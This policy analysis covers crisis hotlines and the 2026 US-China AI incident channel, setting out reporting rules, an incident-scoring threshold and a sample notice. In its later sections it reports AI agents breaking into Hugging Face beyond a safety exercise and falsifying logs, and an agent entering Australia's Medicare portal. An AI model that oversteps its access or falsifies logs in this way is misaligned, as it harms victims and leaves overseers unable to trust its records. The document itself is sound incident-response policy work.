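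Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to such an order, but it is clear that the Russian government received Norway's warning and did not pass it to the people who needed it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the warning would have reached them if it had gone through Russia's risk reduction centre, which was in the Ministry of Defence. That is plausible, though the centre would still have had to alert the radar crews in time.

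### Unanswered calls to China

The United States and China agreed on a leaders' hotline in April 1998, 27 years after American officials discussed proposing one. On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American officials then spent hours trying to reach Chinese counterparts by telephone. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

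The calls seem to have failed because the officials receiving them could not or would not speak before their leaders had decided on a position. Another phone line would not have given them the authority to speak sooner. In November 2007 the two defence ministries agreed to set up their own line, which also depended on someone being willing to answer.

On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying on military sites. Immediately afterwards, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, but China refused. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had also suspended several regular military talks the previous August, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan.

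In 2023 the request reached Chinese officials, who turned it down. Some American officials see calls in a crisis as a safety measure that both countries should keep whatever their disagreements. Chinese officials have often treated the calls as part of the wider relationship and as something they can suspend to show disapproval. A government also has less reason to answer a hotline if it expects the other side to use it to excuse provocative behaviour.

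China exchanges routine notices with some other countries. Under agreements from 1996 and 1997, it shares information about border forces with Russia and three Central Asian states, and it has a separate agreement with Russia on missile launches. Gottemoeller and Zhukov nevertheless consider the Chinese government unused to routine exchanges without constant supervision from above. This could also affect the AI incident line that, according to Kelly and colleagues, American officials announced in September 2026.

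### India's silence about a missile

On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It killed nobody and was unarmed, but Pakistani officers could not have known it was unarmed while it was in the air. India did not immediately explain what had happened, although a hotline connected the two countries' heads of military operations. Pakistan announced the incident the next day, and India admitted the accident on March 11. It blamed a technical fault during maintenance and later dismissed three air force officers.

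This time the warning never left India, where the accident happened. India and Pakistan's agreement to notify each other of missile tests did not apply, because it covers only planned tests of ballistic missiles, and this was an accidental launch of a cruise missile. An Indian officer might also have hesitated to report a mistake to a rival before superiors had established the facts.

The missile flew for less than seven minutes, so even a prompt call might have arrived after it landed. But a call could have influenced Pakistan's response in the hours that followed. Pakistan had no explanation from India, but its restraint kept the incident from getting worse.

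### A joint centre that never opened

The United States and Russia once planned to do more than exchange messages. On June 4, 2000, they agreed to open a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where officers from both countries would work side by side and share warning-system data on missile and space launches. If one country's system raised a false alarm, the other country's officers could check it against their own data within minutes.

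Around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers worked together at a temporary centre in Colorado Springs in case the date change caused computer errors in the warning systems. That centre had a limited task and a fixed deadline. The later plan for a permanent centre had neither, and negotiations stalled over taxes and liability for accidents during construction. Relations then worsened, and the permanent centre never opened.

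### Why some lines get used

The volume of traffic varies greatly, even between the same two countries.

| Line | Who communicates | Known traffic |
|---|---|---|
| US-Russian line over Syria | Air operations centres | Up to 10–12 calls a day |
| US notification centre | Duty officers | About 5,000 notices with all partners in 2022 |
| US-Soviet hotline | Heads of government | 20 messages during the 1967 war |
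| Cyber notices at the US centre | Duty officers | 26 in six years |
| US-Russian line over Ukraine | Military officers | One use by November 2022 |

The Syria hotline, which Miller describes from press reports, was immediately useful to the American and Russian air forces because their pilots flew close together and either side could lose an aircraft if it did not know the other's plans. The officers who made the calls also controlled the flights, so they could act on what they heard without waiting for ministers. In Ukraine, American forces were not fighting alongside or near Russian ones in the same way, so there was much less to coordinate.

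Heavy traffic is not always a sign of success. The leaders' hotline should be quiet in peacetime, and hourly tests can keep it ready without political messages. At a notification centre, regular notices also give staff practice at handling real information. But this traffic usually comes from agreements that require reporting, so it can collapse when those agreements break down, as it did after Russia suspended New START.

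It matters who receives a message and what that person is allowed to do with it. At the risk reduction centres, duty officers can accept a notice, translate it and pass it on without asking permission. In 1995 the Norwegian notice reached an office that did not pass it to the radar crews. In 2001 American officials could not find anyone in China who was ready to talk.

The sender's incentives may matter even more. A country that announces a planned missile test reduces the risk that a rival will mistake it for an attack, while a country that reports an accident has to admit a failure it may hope nobody will notice. Suppose a government loses 2 units of reputation if it admits an accident, and 10 if it hides the accident and is found out. If officials care only about these losses, they will report when the chance of discovery is at least 20% (2 ÷ 10). At a 10% chance, hiding the accident loses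 them only 1 unit on average, so they stay silent.

Independent monitoring can make an accident line more useful. After Chernobyl, Soviet officials and other governments knew that foreign instruments, like Sweden's, could expose a large release of radiation within days. The Indian government could not have hidden its missile for long, since Pakistan had the wreckage, yet it still waited two days to acknowledge the launch. Officials may delay even when they expect discovery, unless someone has the authority to send a first notice before the investigation is complete.

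## What the United States and China agreed on AI incidents in 2026

On September 25 and 26, 2026, the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Each government published its own short account of the agreement. Officials have since added details in speeches and interviews, but they have not publicly stated any rules for using the channel.

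### Earlier talks that lapsed

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Both called the meeting "constructive", as Xu and Yang (2024) reported in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*. They seem to have had different aims. The American side, led by the White House National Security Council and the State Department, concentrated on safety and national security. China treated the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

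That August, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing. A Chinese press release on the visit, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), indicated that a second round would follow. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House included in its written account of the meeting. The second round of AI talks never took place. When Xiao (2026) wrote *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* in September, the two countries had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

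### The talks before the September summit

Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On May 19, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Reuters reported in July that the two countries were planning the dialogue. Asia Times (2026) expected the September summit to cover intellectual property as well as the risks of frontier models. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators were arguing that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage in AI.

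Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade talks, did most of the preparatory work. Their teams met in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23. China's Commerce Ministry later said the two men had agreed to set up the AI dialogue within the existing trade consultations and had already held its first session (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). In the talks before the summit, Bessent concentrated on the incident channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

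Placing AI within the trade talks helps because Bessent and He meet often and have their leaders' attention, but it also exposes the AI dialogue to trade disputes. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the two countries extended their trade truce by only two months beyond November 10. China suspended several military talks in 2022 over an unrelated dispute about Taiwan, so it could plausibly suspend this dialogue over tariffs.

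### Two texts and two names for the technology

The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on September 25. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the text. The Chinese government published its list of eight points on September 26. The State Council, China's cabinet, put the list on its website, and the state news agency distributed it in Chinese and English, with the English version titled *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

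| Point | White House | Chinese government, in English | Chinese government, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | "super intelligence (SI)" | "AI" | "Artificial intelligence" (人工智能) |
| Agreement on the name | Leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | None | None |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it | They agree to establish it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | In November this year |
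| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents, without the word "bilateral" |

The Chinese text omits "bilateral", but this changes little because its sentence begins with "both sides agree". The two texts also differ slightly on timing, since a session in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Both governments wrote only that they had agreed to establish the channel, not that it already existed.

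The two governments disagree most clearly about what to call the technology. Trump wants American documents to use "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He also wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", but the Chinese government kept its own term.

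So far the difference in terms is mostly symbolic, because American officials use "SI" for what others call AI. It could cause practical problems if the two sides draft a definition. The White House applied the new term to "the applicable emerging technologies" without listing them, and researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If a fairly simple program shut down a hospital in the other country, an official reluctant to report it could argue that no super intelligence was involved.

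The Chinese list ends with an agreement between the two militaries, separate from the AI channel, to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also treats the two as distinct. The separation suggests that the AI channel is civilian, but officials would still have to decide which line to use if an AI system in a weapon malfunctioned.

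### What Bessent said on November 10

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

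The word "serious" implies a threshold, which neither government had mentioned in September. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the negotiators had earlier discussed notices of incidents that reached the level of national security, which could be a much higher threshold than Bessent's "serious". The exchange of testing methods would also be new, but Bessent said only that he expected it.

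### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this. The agreement is therefore less firm than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, although it covers much more.

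Its scope is also uncertain, because Bessent described it differently within one interview. He first spoke of "any military decisions that SI makes", which could include choosing a single target. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Under the narrower versions, an AI system could presumably still direct small attacks by itself.

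Bessent didn't explain what involvement means either, and an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds is at least formally involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to look for red lines both can accept.

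The Chinese account is weaker. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This proposal is about AI in general and does not confirm a promise about military operations.

Trump was also vague. When a reporter in Shenzhen asked him what minimal safety measures would involve, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails, but on November 20 he announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". The White House had not answered a request for more information when Frudd (2026) published *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times.

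### Whether the November round took place

It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting was the promised November round of the dialogue. The leaders discussed AI there, and The Korea Times had suggested in September that the promised exchange referred to their meeting. But the Commerce Ministry had described a dialogue led by Bessent and He, with its own sessions. *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report of November 20 carried by Mint, mentions only one meeting between Bessent and He, an earlier one at which they created the dialogue. Bloomberg's report and the Reuters and VOA accounts of the summit mention no new rules for the incident channel.

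The two governments kept their promise to meet, if the leaders' conversation counts, but announced no progress on the channel. They may have settled some details in private. The next obvious opportunity is the G20 summit in December at Trump's Doral resort in Miami, where both leaders said they would meet (CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*). Neither government committed to an AI session there in its September text.

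No rules have been published after two months, but the US-Soviet hotline took about six months to negotiate, so it is too early to conclude that the plan has failed.

### What the public statements leave open

The most basic question is what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash would qualify (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Each would involve different officials and secrets. Bessent has suggested that future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and AI that helps terrorists or other non-state groups obtain cyber or biological weapons (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). He described these as subjects for discussion, so the governments may not have to report every such case.

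Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but a treasury secretary cannot monitor messages around the clock, and neither man's staff would normally investigate a rogue program. The channel could fail the way American calls to China did in 2001 unless someone at each end has the authority to accept a notice and act on it without waiting for a political decision.

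The statements also don't require either side to send a notice. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) paraphrases Bessent as saying that either side "should be able to" warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, which sounds more like permission than an obligation. "Promptly" could also mean minutes or weeks, whereas the 1971 nuclear accidents agreement required immediate notice.

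The two sides also have not said what happens after an alert. The receiving government might want technical data to stop an attack, a promise that the sender had shut the system down, or permission to ask questions. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, researcher Christopher LaRoche called the hotline a possible "step in the right direction" but found it unclear how either government would convince the other that an incident was not a deliberate attack.

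### Other countries and companies

The September texts give no role to any third country. Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for talks in Shenzhen and said that all three generally agreed on the need to watch some uses of AI for security threats, but Russia is not part of the channel. China's Foreign Ministry called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI governance, but it wants the United Nations to play the central role. Countries that suffer an incident involving an American or Chinese model, as Australia did, therefore cannot count on being warned through this arrangement.

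Companies have no stated role either, although they would probably be the first to know about many incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government might never receive the warnings it had promised to pass on.

### How far the relationship may allow it to go

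Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. He still sees value in a dialogue that helps the two governments understand the risks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm. He thinks Trump is more willing to allow talks because he is confident in the American lead, but Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

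Other American analysts also have modest expectations. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, though she said even a small agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic first step is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

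At least one Chinese scholar has similar expectations. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that a Tsinghua researcher called a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrower work, including incident communication, joint or parallel exercises and talks on terminology.

Events around the Shenzhen summit support McGuire's caution. On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Four days later, in the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said that any AI-based attack comes from them. The break-in at Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models seems to contradict that claim. Bessent's accusation also gives Beijing a reason not to report an accident, because Washington could use the report as evidence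 against China.

Even so, the two sides could probably go further without settling their rivalry. Naming duty officers and testing a line would not slow either country's AI companies or reveal how their models work. Sharing details of an actual incident would be harder. Triolo thinks that the channel could stay useful when tensions rise, but that its survival would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

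## How an AI incident warning would travel from a company to a foreign government

A company will usually hold the first evidence of an AI incident. Before a foreign government could act on a warning, the company's engineers would have to recognise the event and tell officials at home, who would have to decide that it was serious enough to report abroad. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for such warnings but have not published a procedure, so the steps and target times in this table are only a sketch of how one could work.

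| Step | Who acts | Target time | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer, or the organisation harmed | None possible | Nobody recognises the source |
| Report at home | The developer's duty manager | 1 hour | Lawyers wait for certainty |
| Assess | Government technical staff and the developer's engineers | 2 hours | Officials lack access or skills |
| Apply the threshold | A duty officer | 30 minutes | The decision moves up to ministers |
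| Authenticate and send | The notification centre | 15 minutes | Someone forges or blocks the message |
| Receive and reply | The foreign centre, then network defenders | 15 minutes to acknowledge, 24 hours to answer | The notice stops at the wrong ministry |
| Close | Both centres | 30 days | A copy of the agent is still running |

If every step met its target, the foreign centre would acknowledge the first notice four hours after the developer recognised the incident. But if each of the first six steps independently works 90% of the time, a warning gets through only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). For a warning to get through 90% of the time, each step would have to work more than 98% of the time.

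### When the victim notices first

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its August 2026 technical report. If the victim had been a foreign government and had asked Washington on July 14 whether an American AI was responsible, Washington could not have answered because nobody yet knew.

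The channel would therefore have to carry questions as well as warnings. The victim's government would describe the intrusion, including the times and network addresses, and the other government would ask its AI companies, possibly several of them, to check their records. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less involved incidents.

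American officials would need to know whom to call at the company. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on oversight of the most powerful models, would make each large developer give the Commerce Department three points of contact, but none of those contacts would have to be available at night.

### What companies must report at home

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The report can be short. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its contents as the date, a plain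 statement of what happened, the reason it qualifies and whether the company was using the model internally.

The law's definition leaves out many incidents that could alarm another country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent could spend three days inside a foreign ministry's network without meeting either test. Even when an incident qualifies, a state emergency office would have to pass the report to the US federal government before anyone could warn the Chinese government.

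The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, including two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. But the rules mainly concern harm to networks in China. A Chinese developer whose AI agent broke into an American bank might not have to report it, so Beijing could learn of the break-in much later than it would of one at a Chinese bank, if at all.

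Two American bills would create a federal duty to report. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have enough facts to reasonably believe it has occurred. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, says an earlier draft allowed 15 days. Theft of model weights and loss of control would count as incidents even if nobody was hurt, though the bill does not define "loss of control".

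The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It lets the Commerce Department raise that figure but not lower it. If better software allows smaller training runs to produce dangerous models, more incidents worth reporting could fall outside the law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would set a longer deadline of seven days, or less if serious harm is imminent or continuing, but it covers more. Developers would have to report a model that tried to get unauthorised access to other systems, near misses where only luck prevented an incident, and dangerous capabilities that have not yet caused one. Officials would want to keep most of the capability reports away from a rival, so they would need to separate them from incident reports as they arrived.

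| Rule | Status | Who receives the report | Normal deadline | Faster deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | California's emergency office | 15 days | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| EU AI Act and code | In force; code voluntary | EU AI Office | Up to 15 days under the code | 2 days for critical infrastructure |
| China's cyber-incident rules | In force | Regulators and police | 4 hours for most operators | 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
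| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Commerce Department | 72 hours | 24 hours, to law enforcement |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Commerce Department | 7 days | For Commerce to set |

Neither bill has passed the House. In September, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican author of the FRONTIER Act, said he hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the House could vote on a combined AI bill in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December 1, his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would require companies to report more kinds of safety incidents. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced in a House with a Democratic majority.

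The two versions of the FRONTIER Act also treat state laws differently. The July text would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on AI developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 as one of the laws affected. Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws. Under both versions, the federal government would receive reports directly, which would make it easier to warn another country quickly.

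Neither the summary of the FRONTIER Act nor the text of the AI Incident Reporting Act provides for warning a foreign government. The AI Incident Reporting Act lets the Commerce Department share reports with other American agencies. It also limits how officials may use the reports, except when they are responding to a risk to national security or public safety. A lawyer might read that exception as permission to warn Beijing, but a duty officer handling an incident overnight would want clearer permission. Congress could explicitly authorise officials to send a short summary abroad without waiting for the company's consent.

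### Assessing an unfinished incident

After receiving a report, officials would need to find out whether the incident was continuing and whether it had reached another country. They would depend on the developer's engineers, who know the system best but may want to play down their employer's mistake. Paul Triolo told VOA that the technical staff could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. In the United States, one team could draw on both CAISI and the State Department's notification centre.

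The procedure should name an office and its deputies, because an individual on the contact list may have left by the time a foreign duty officer calls in an emergency. President Trump, for example, recently replaced the White House cyber director after a series of technology outages, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Two hours may be enough to learn that an agent is out of control and roughly where it has gone, but probably not to explain why. The convention that governments agreed after Chernobyl handles a similar problem by requiring a basic notice first and the details later. Officials may also have less time than they expect to keep an incident confidential. If an incident posed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to inform ten congressional leaders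 within 48 hours. A notice sent to a foreign government after that could arrive later than the news reports.

The government would also want to tell the foreign government that the agent had stopped. Trahan's summary says the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An agent reading files on a foreign government's server would probably not meet that definition, so officials would have to rely on the company to shut it down. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on July 23, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to shut them down, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

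### A threshold that officers can apply in half an hour

The threshold should consider the damage an incident causes, how far it has spread and how much it looks like an attack. A threshold based only on damage would miss the incidents most likely to cause mistaken retaliation. An agent that enters a military network and breaks nothing may frighten the other government more than one that causes an expensive fault in a shop's website. In this illustrative version, an officer gives each of the three features zero, one or two points.

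| Feature | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | None found | Data exposed, money lost or a service interrupted | Death, injury or loss of an essential service |
| Spread | Only the developer's own systems | Other systems in the same country | Systems in the other country |
| Resemblance to an attack | Clearly a fault | Unauthorised access to private systems | Unauthorised access to government, military or essential systems |

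If the incident's total score was 0 to 2, the government would not have to send anything. At 3, it could send a voluntary notice. At 4, it would have to send one within 24 hours, and at 5 or 6, as soon as the officer finished scoring. Any incident that touched nuclear command or missile-warning systems would also go straight to the leaders, whatever its score.

Kyle Chan's example for VOA, an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, would score 6 if the hospital were in the other country. A market crash in both countries caused by an obvious fault in trading programs would score 3, so a notice would be voluntary. A stolen model that had not yet done any harm would also score 3 at most, unless the thieves broke into government or other essential systems. Some people would think that too low, since the thieves might use the model against either country. Negotiators could add an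 exception for theft, but a government is unlikely to promise to tell its rival each time a company has a valuable model stolen.

Officers will often have to score an incident before they know how much harm it has done. They should use the highest score that the evidence makes plausible, then send a correction if that score turns out to be too high. Waiting for certainty could delay warnings most for the most serious incidents, because those take the longest to investigate.

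### A sample message

A first notice could fit on one page. This one describes an imaginary incident.

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 0007, March 14, 2027, 09:40 UTC |
| Type | Urgent first notice; provisional score 5 |
| Event | An AI agent operated by a US company entered computers it had no permission to use. No US government agency ordered or approved this. |
| Known effects | Access to one provincial health network in China since about 02:00 UTC. No damage confirmed. |
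| Control | The company shut down the agent at 08:55 UTC. We do not yet know whether copies are running elsewhere. |
| How to check | Traffic from the attached network addresses should have stopped by 09:00 UTC. |
| Request | Please keep your records and tell us about any activity after 09:00 UTC. |
| Next message | By 15:40 UTC, or sooner if the activity resumes |

In the message, the sender admits what it does not know and gives the receiver something to check. It does not name the model or explain how the agent got in. Because the fields are fixed, the two governments could agree on their translation in advance. They could also print both "SI" and "AI" on the form to avoid an argument about terminology.

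The sending centre would sign the message electronically with a key the two sides had exchanged beforehand, and an officer would confirm the message's number through a second channel. Otherwise a criminal or another government could send a fake apology for an attack that never happened, or a fake reassurance about one still under way. The equipment should also be separate from ordinary government networks, because an escaped AI agent might be inside one and able to read or block the warning about itself.

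The receiving officer would acknowledge the notice, pass it to the people defending the affected network and tell the military that the intrusion might be an accident. Within a day, the receiving government would report whether the agent had stopped and what else its investigators had found. The two centres would close the case together, because the sender knows what it has shut down but may not know whether anything is still active on the receiver's network.

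### Two incidents from 2026

The dates of two incidents involving OpenAI's agents show where a warning could have been delayed the most. One was the break-in at Hugging Face, and the other involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. On June 18, an agent gained access to a Medicare data portal. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on September 10.

This table shows the deadlines each of the three American measures would have set if it had been in force and had covered the incident.

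| Measure | Hugging Face, counting from July 20 | Medicare, if OpenAI knew on June 18 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July 23 | June 21 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | July 27 | June 25 |
| SB 53 | August 4 | July 3 |

In the Hugging Face case, the US government might not have received a report under the 72-hour rule until July 23, 12 days after the attack began. An immediate report would have saved only three of those days, because the other nine passed before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. Better monitoring inside AI companies could therefore have helped more than a shorter legal deadline.

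It is also unclear which rules would have covered the attack. California's test for loss of control would not apply, because nobody is known to have died or been injured, but the deception test might apply because the agents falsified logs. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers unauthorised access but excludes some behaviour seen only in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents went well beyond the safety exercise they were taking part in, but the company's lawyers could still have been arguing over whether this exclusion applied when the deadline passed.

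The Hugging Face break-in would probably score 3 on the threshold scale, with one point for each feature, so the American government could have chosen whether to tell the Chinese government. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, the score would have been 5 and the American government would have had to send a notice.

The Medicare access would also score 5 if Australia had such a channel with the United States, because the agent entered another country's government system and may have exposed data. If OpenAI had known about the access on June 18, by September 10 it would have been 81 days past the FRONTIER Act's deadline and faced a penalty of up to $81 million, at the bill's maximum of $1 million a day. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, it would have been 77 days late and faced up to $154 million, at a maximum of $2 million a day. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation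 (McGuireWoods, 2025), which is little for a company with revenue in the billions.

If OpenAI had discovered the access only shortly before September 10, none of these penalties would apply, and the delay would have been another failure of detection. Lawmakers could address this by requiring developers to keep records of what their agents do and to search those records promptly when another organisation reports an intrusion.

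### Reasons a government might refuse to send a warning

A warning can reveal a weakness to a rival. Reports under the AI Incident Reporting Act would describe any known attack route and system vulnerability, which could help a foreign intelligence service repeat the attack. The notice sent to the foreign government can leave out these details, but it would still reveal that an American AI agent had entered a certain kind of network and that its developer had lost control of the agent.

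When the agent has entered the other country's systems, the government there may already know much of this. The secrecy objection is stronger for incidents confined to the home country, but the threshold scale makes most of those notices voluntary. Companies also have reason to fear that a notice will leak. The AI Incident Reporting Act would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, although a victim could still sue over the incident using other evidence.

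A state could also launch an attack on purpose and blame an AI. A denial of intent is poor evidence, because honest and dishonest governments would both send one. A claim that the victim can test is better evidence, such as the minute when the attack traffic will stop. If the traffic stops then, the sender must have reached its source.

A dishonest government could also stop its own attack and call it an accident, and the victim would not know whether that was true. But the attack would be over, which is what the victim most urgently wants. The excuse would become less believable each time a government used it. The agreement should also state that accepting a notice does not mean accepting its explanation or giving up a claim for compensation.

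AI agents can act much faster than governments can exchange messages. A four-hour notice cannot prevent damage from an attack that lasts minutes. The Hugging Face attack lasted three days, so a notice could have arrived in time if OpenAI had recognised its agents on the first day. Even after an attack has finished, a warning can influence people who are deciding whether to retaliate, but it would do little if the victim's systems struck back automatically. To save time, governments could also let the developer's engineers talk directly to the people defending the affected network while the official notice was on its way.

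The other side may not answer a call, as American officials found when they phoned China in 2001 and 2023. Those calls needed someone with the authority to talk, but a duty officer can get the information in a written notice just by opening it. An automatic receipt would show the sender whether the notice had arrived, and if it had not, the sender could resend it through an embassy. China could still stop staffing its end during a political dispute. That would make the channel worse, but the United States would still have reason to explain an accident because it would be the country at risk of retaliation.

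### False alarms and tired officers

Dangerous incidents will probably be rare among company reports, so even careful officers could send mostly false alarms. Suppose an American centre receives 1,000 reports a year, ten of which describe incidents that could seriously harm or alarm China. If officers correctly select 90% of those ten and wrongly select 5% of the other 990, they would send nine justified warnings and about 50 unnecessary ones, so about 85% of their warnings would be false alarms.

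A Chinese officer who found more than five out of six urgent messages irrelevant would soon stop treating them as urgent. The share of justified warnings would rise only to 17% if every dangerous incident were found, but to 48% if the share of non-dangerous incidents selected by mistake fell from 5% to 1%.

A second group of officers could check the selected reports. If this group had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about eight justified warnings and two or three unnecessary ones would pass both checks, so 77% of urgent warnings would be justified. But both groups would read the same company report and might repeat its mistakes, which would make the second check less useful.

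The centre could send the other 48 or so selected reports as routine notices. About one of them would describe a dangerous incident that the second group had wrongly downgraded, but the Chinese centre would still have the information. It would receive only about 11 urgent messages a year, few enough that it could take each one seriously.

### What carries over from the nuclear lines

An AI channel would need round-the-clock staff and frequent tests of the link, as the American and Russian notification centres have. The United States and China could start such tests before they agree on a definition of an incident.

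Drills would find problems that a simple test misses. One drill could follow the dates of the Hugging Face case, with the Chinese team reporting an intrusion on the first day and the American team not knowing its source until the tenth. Another could start with a false warning that the sender had to withdraw. Staff would practise admitting that they did not know something or had been wrong, which may be harder than sending a well-prepared notice.

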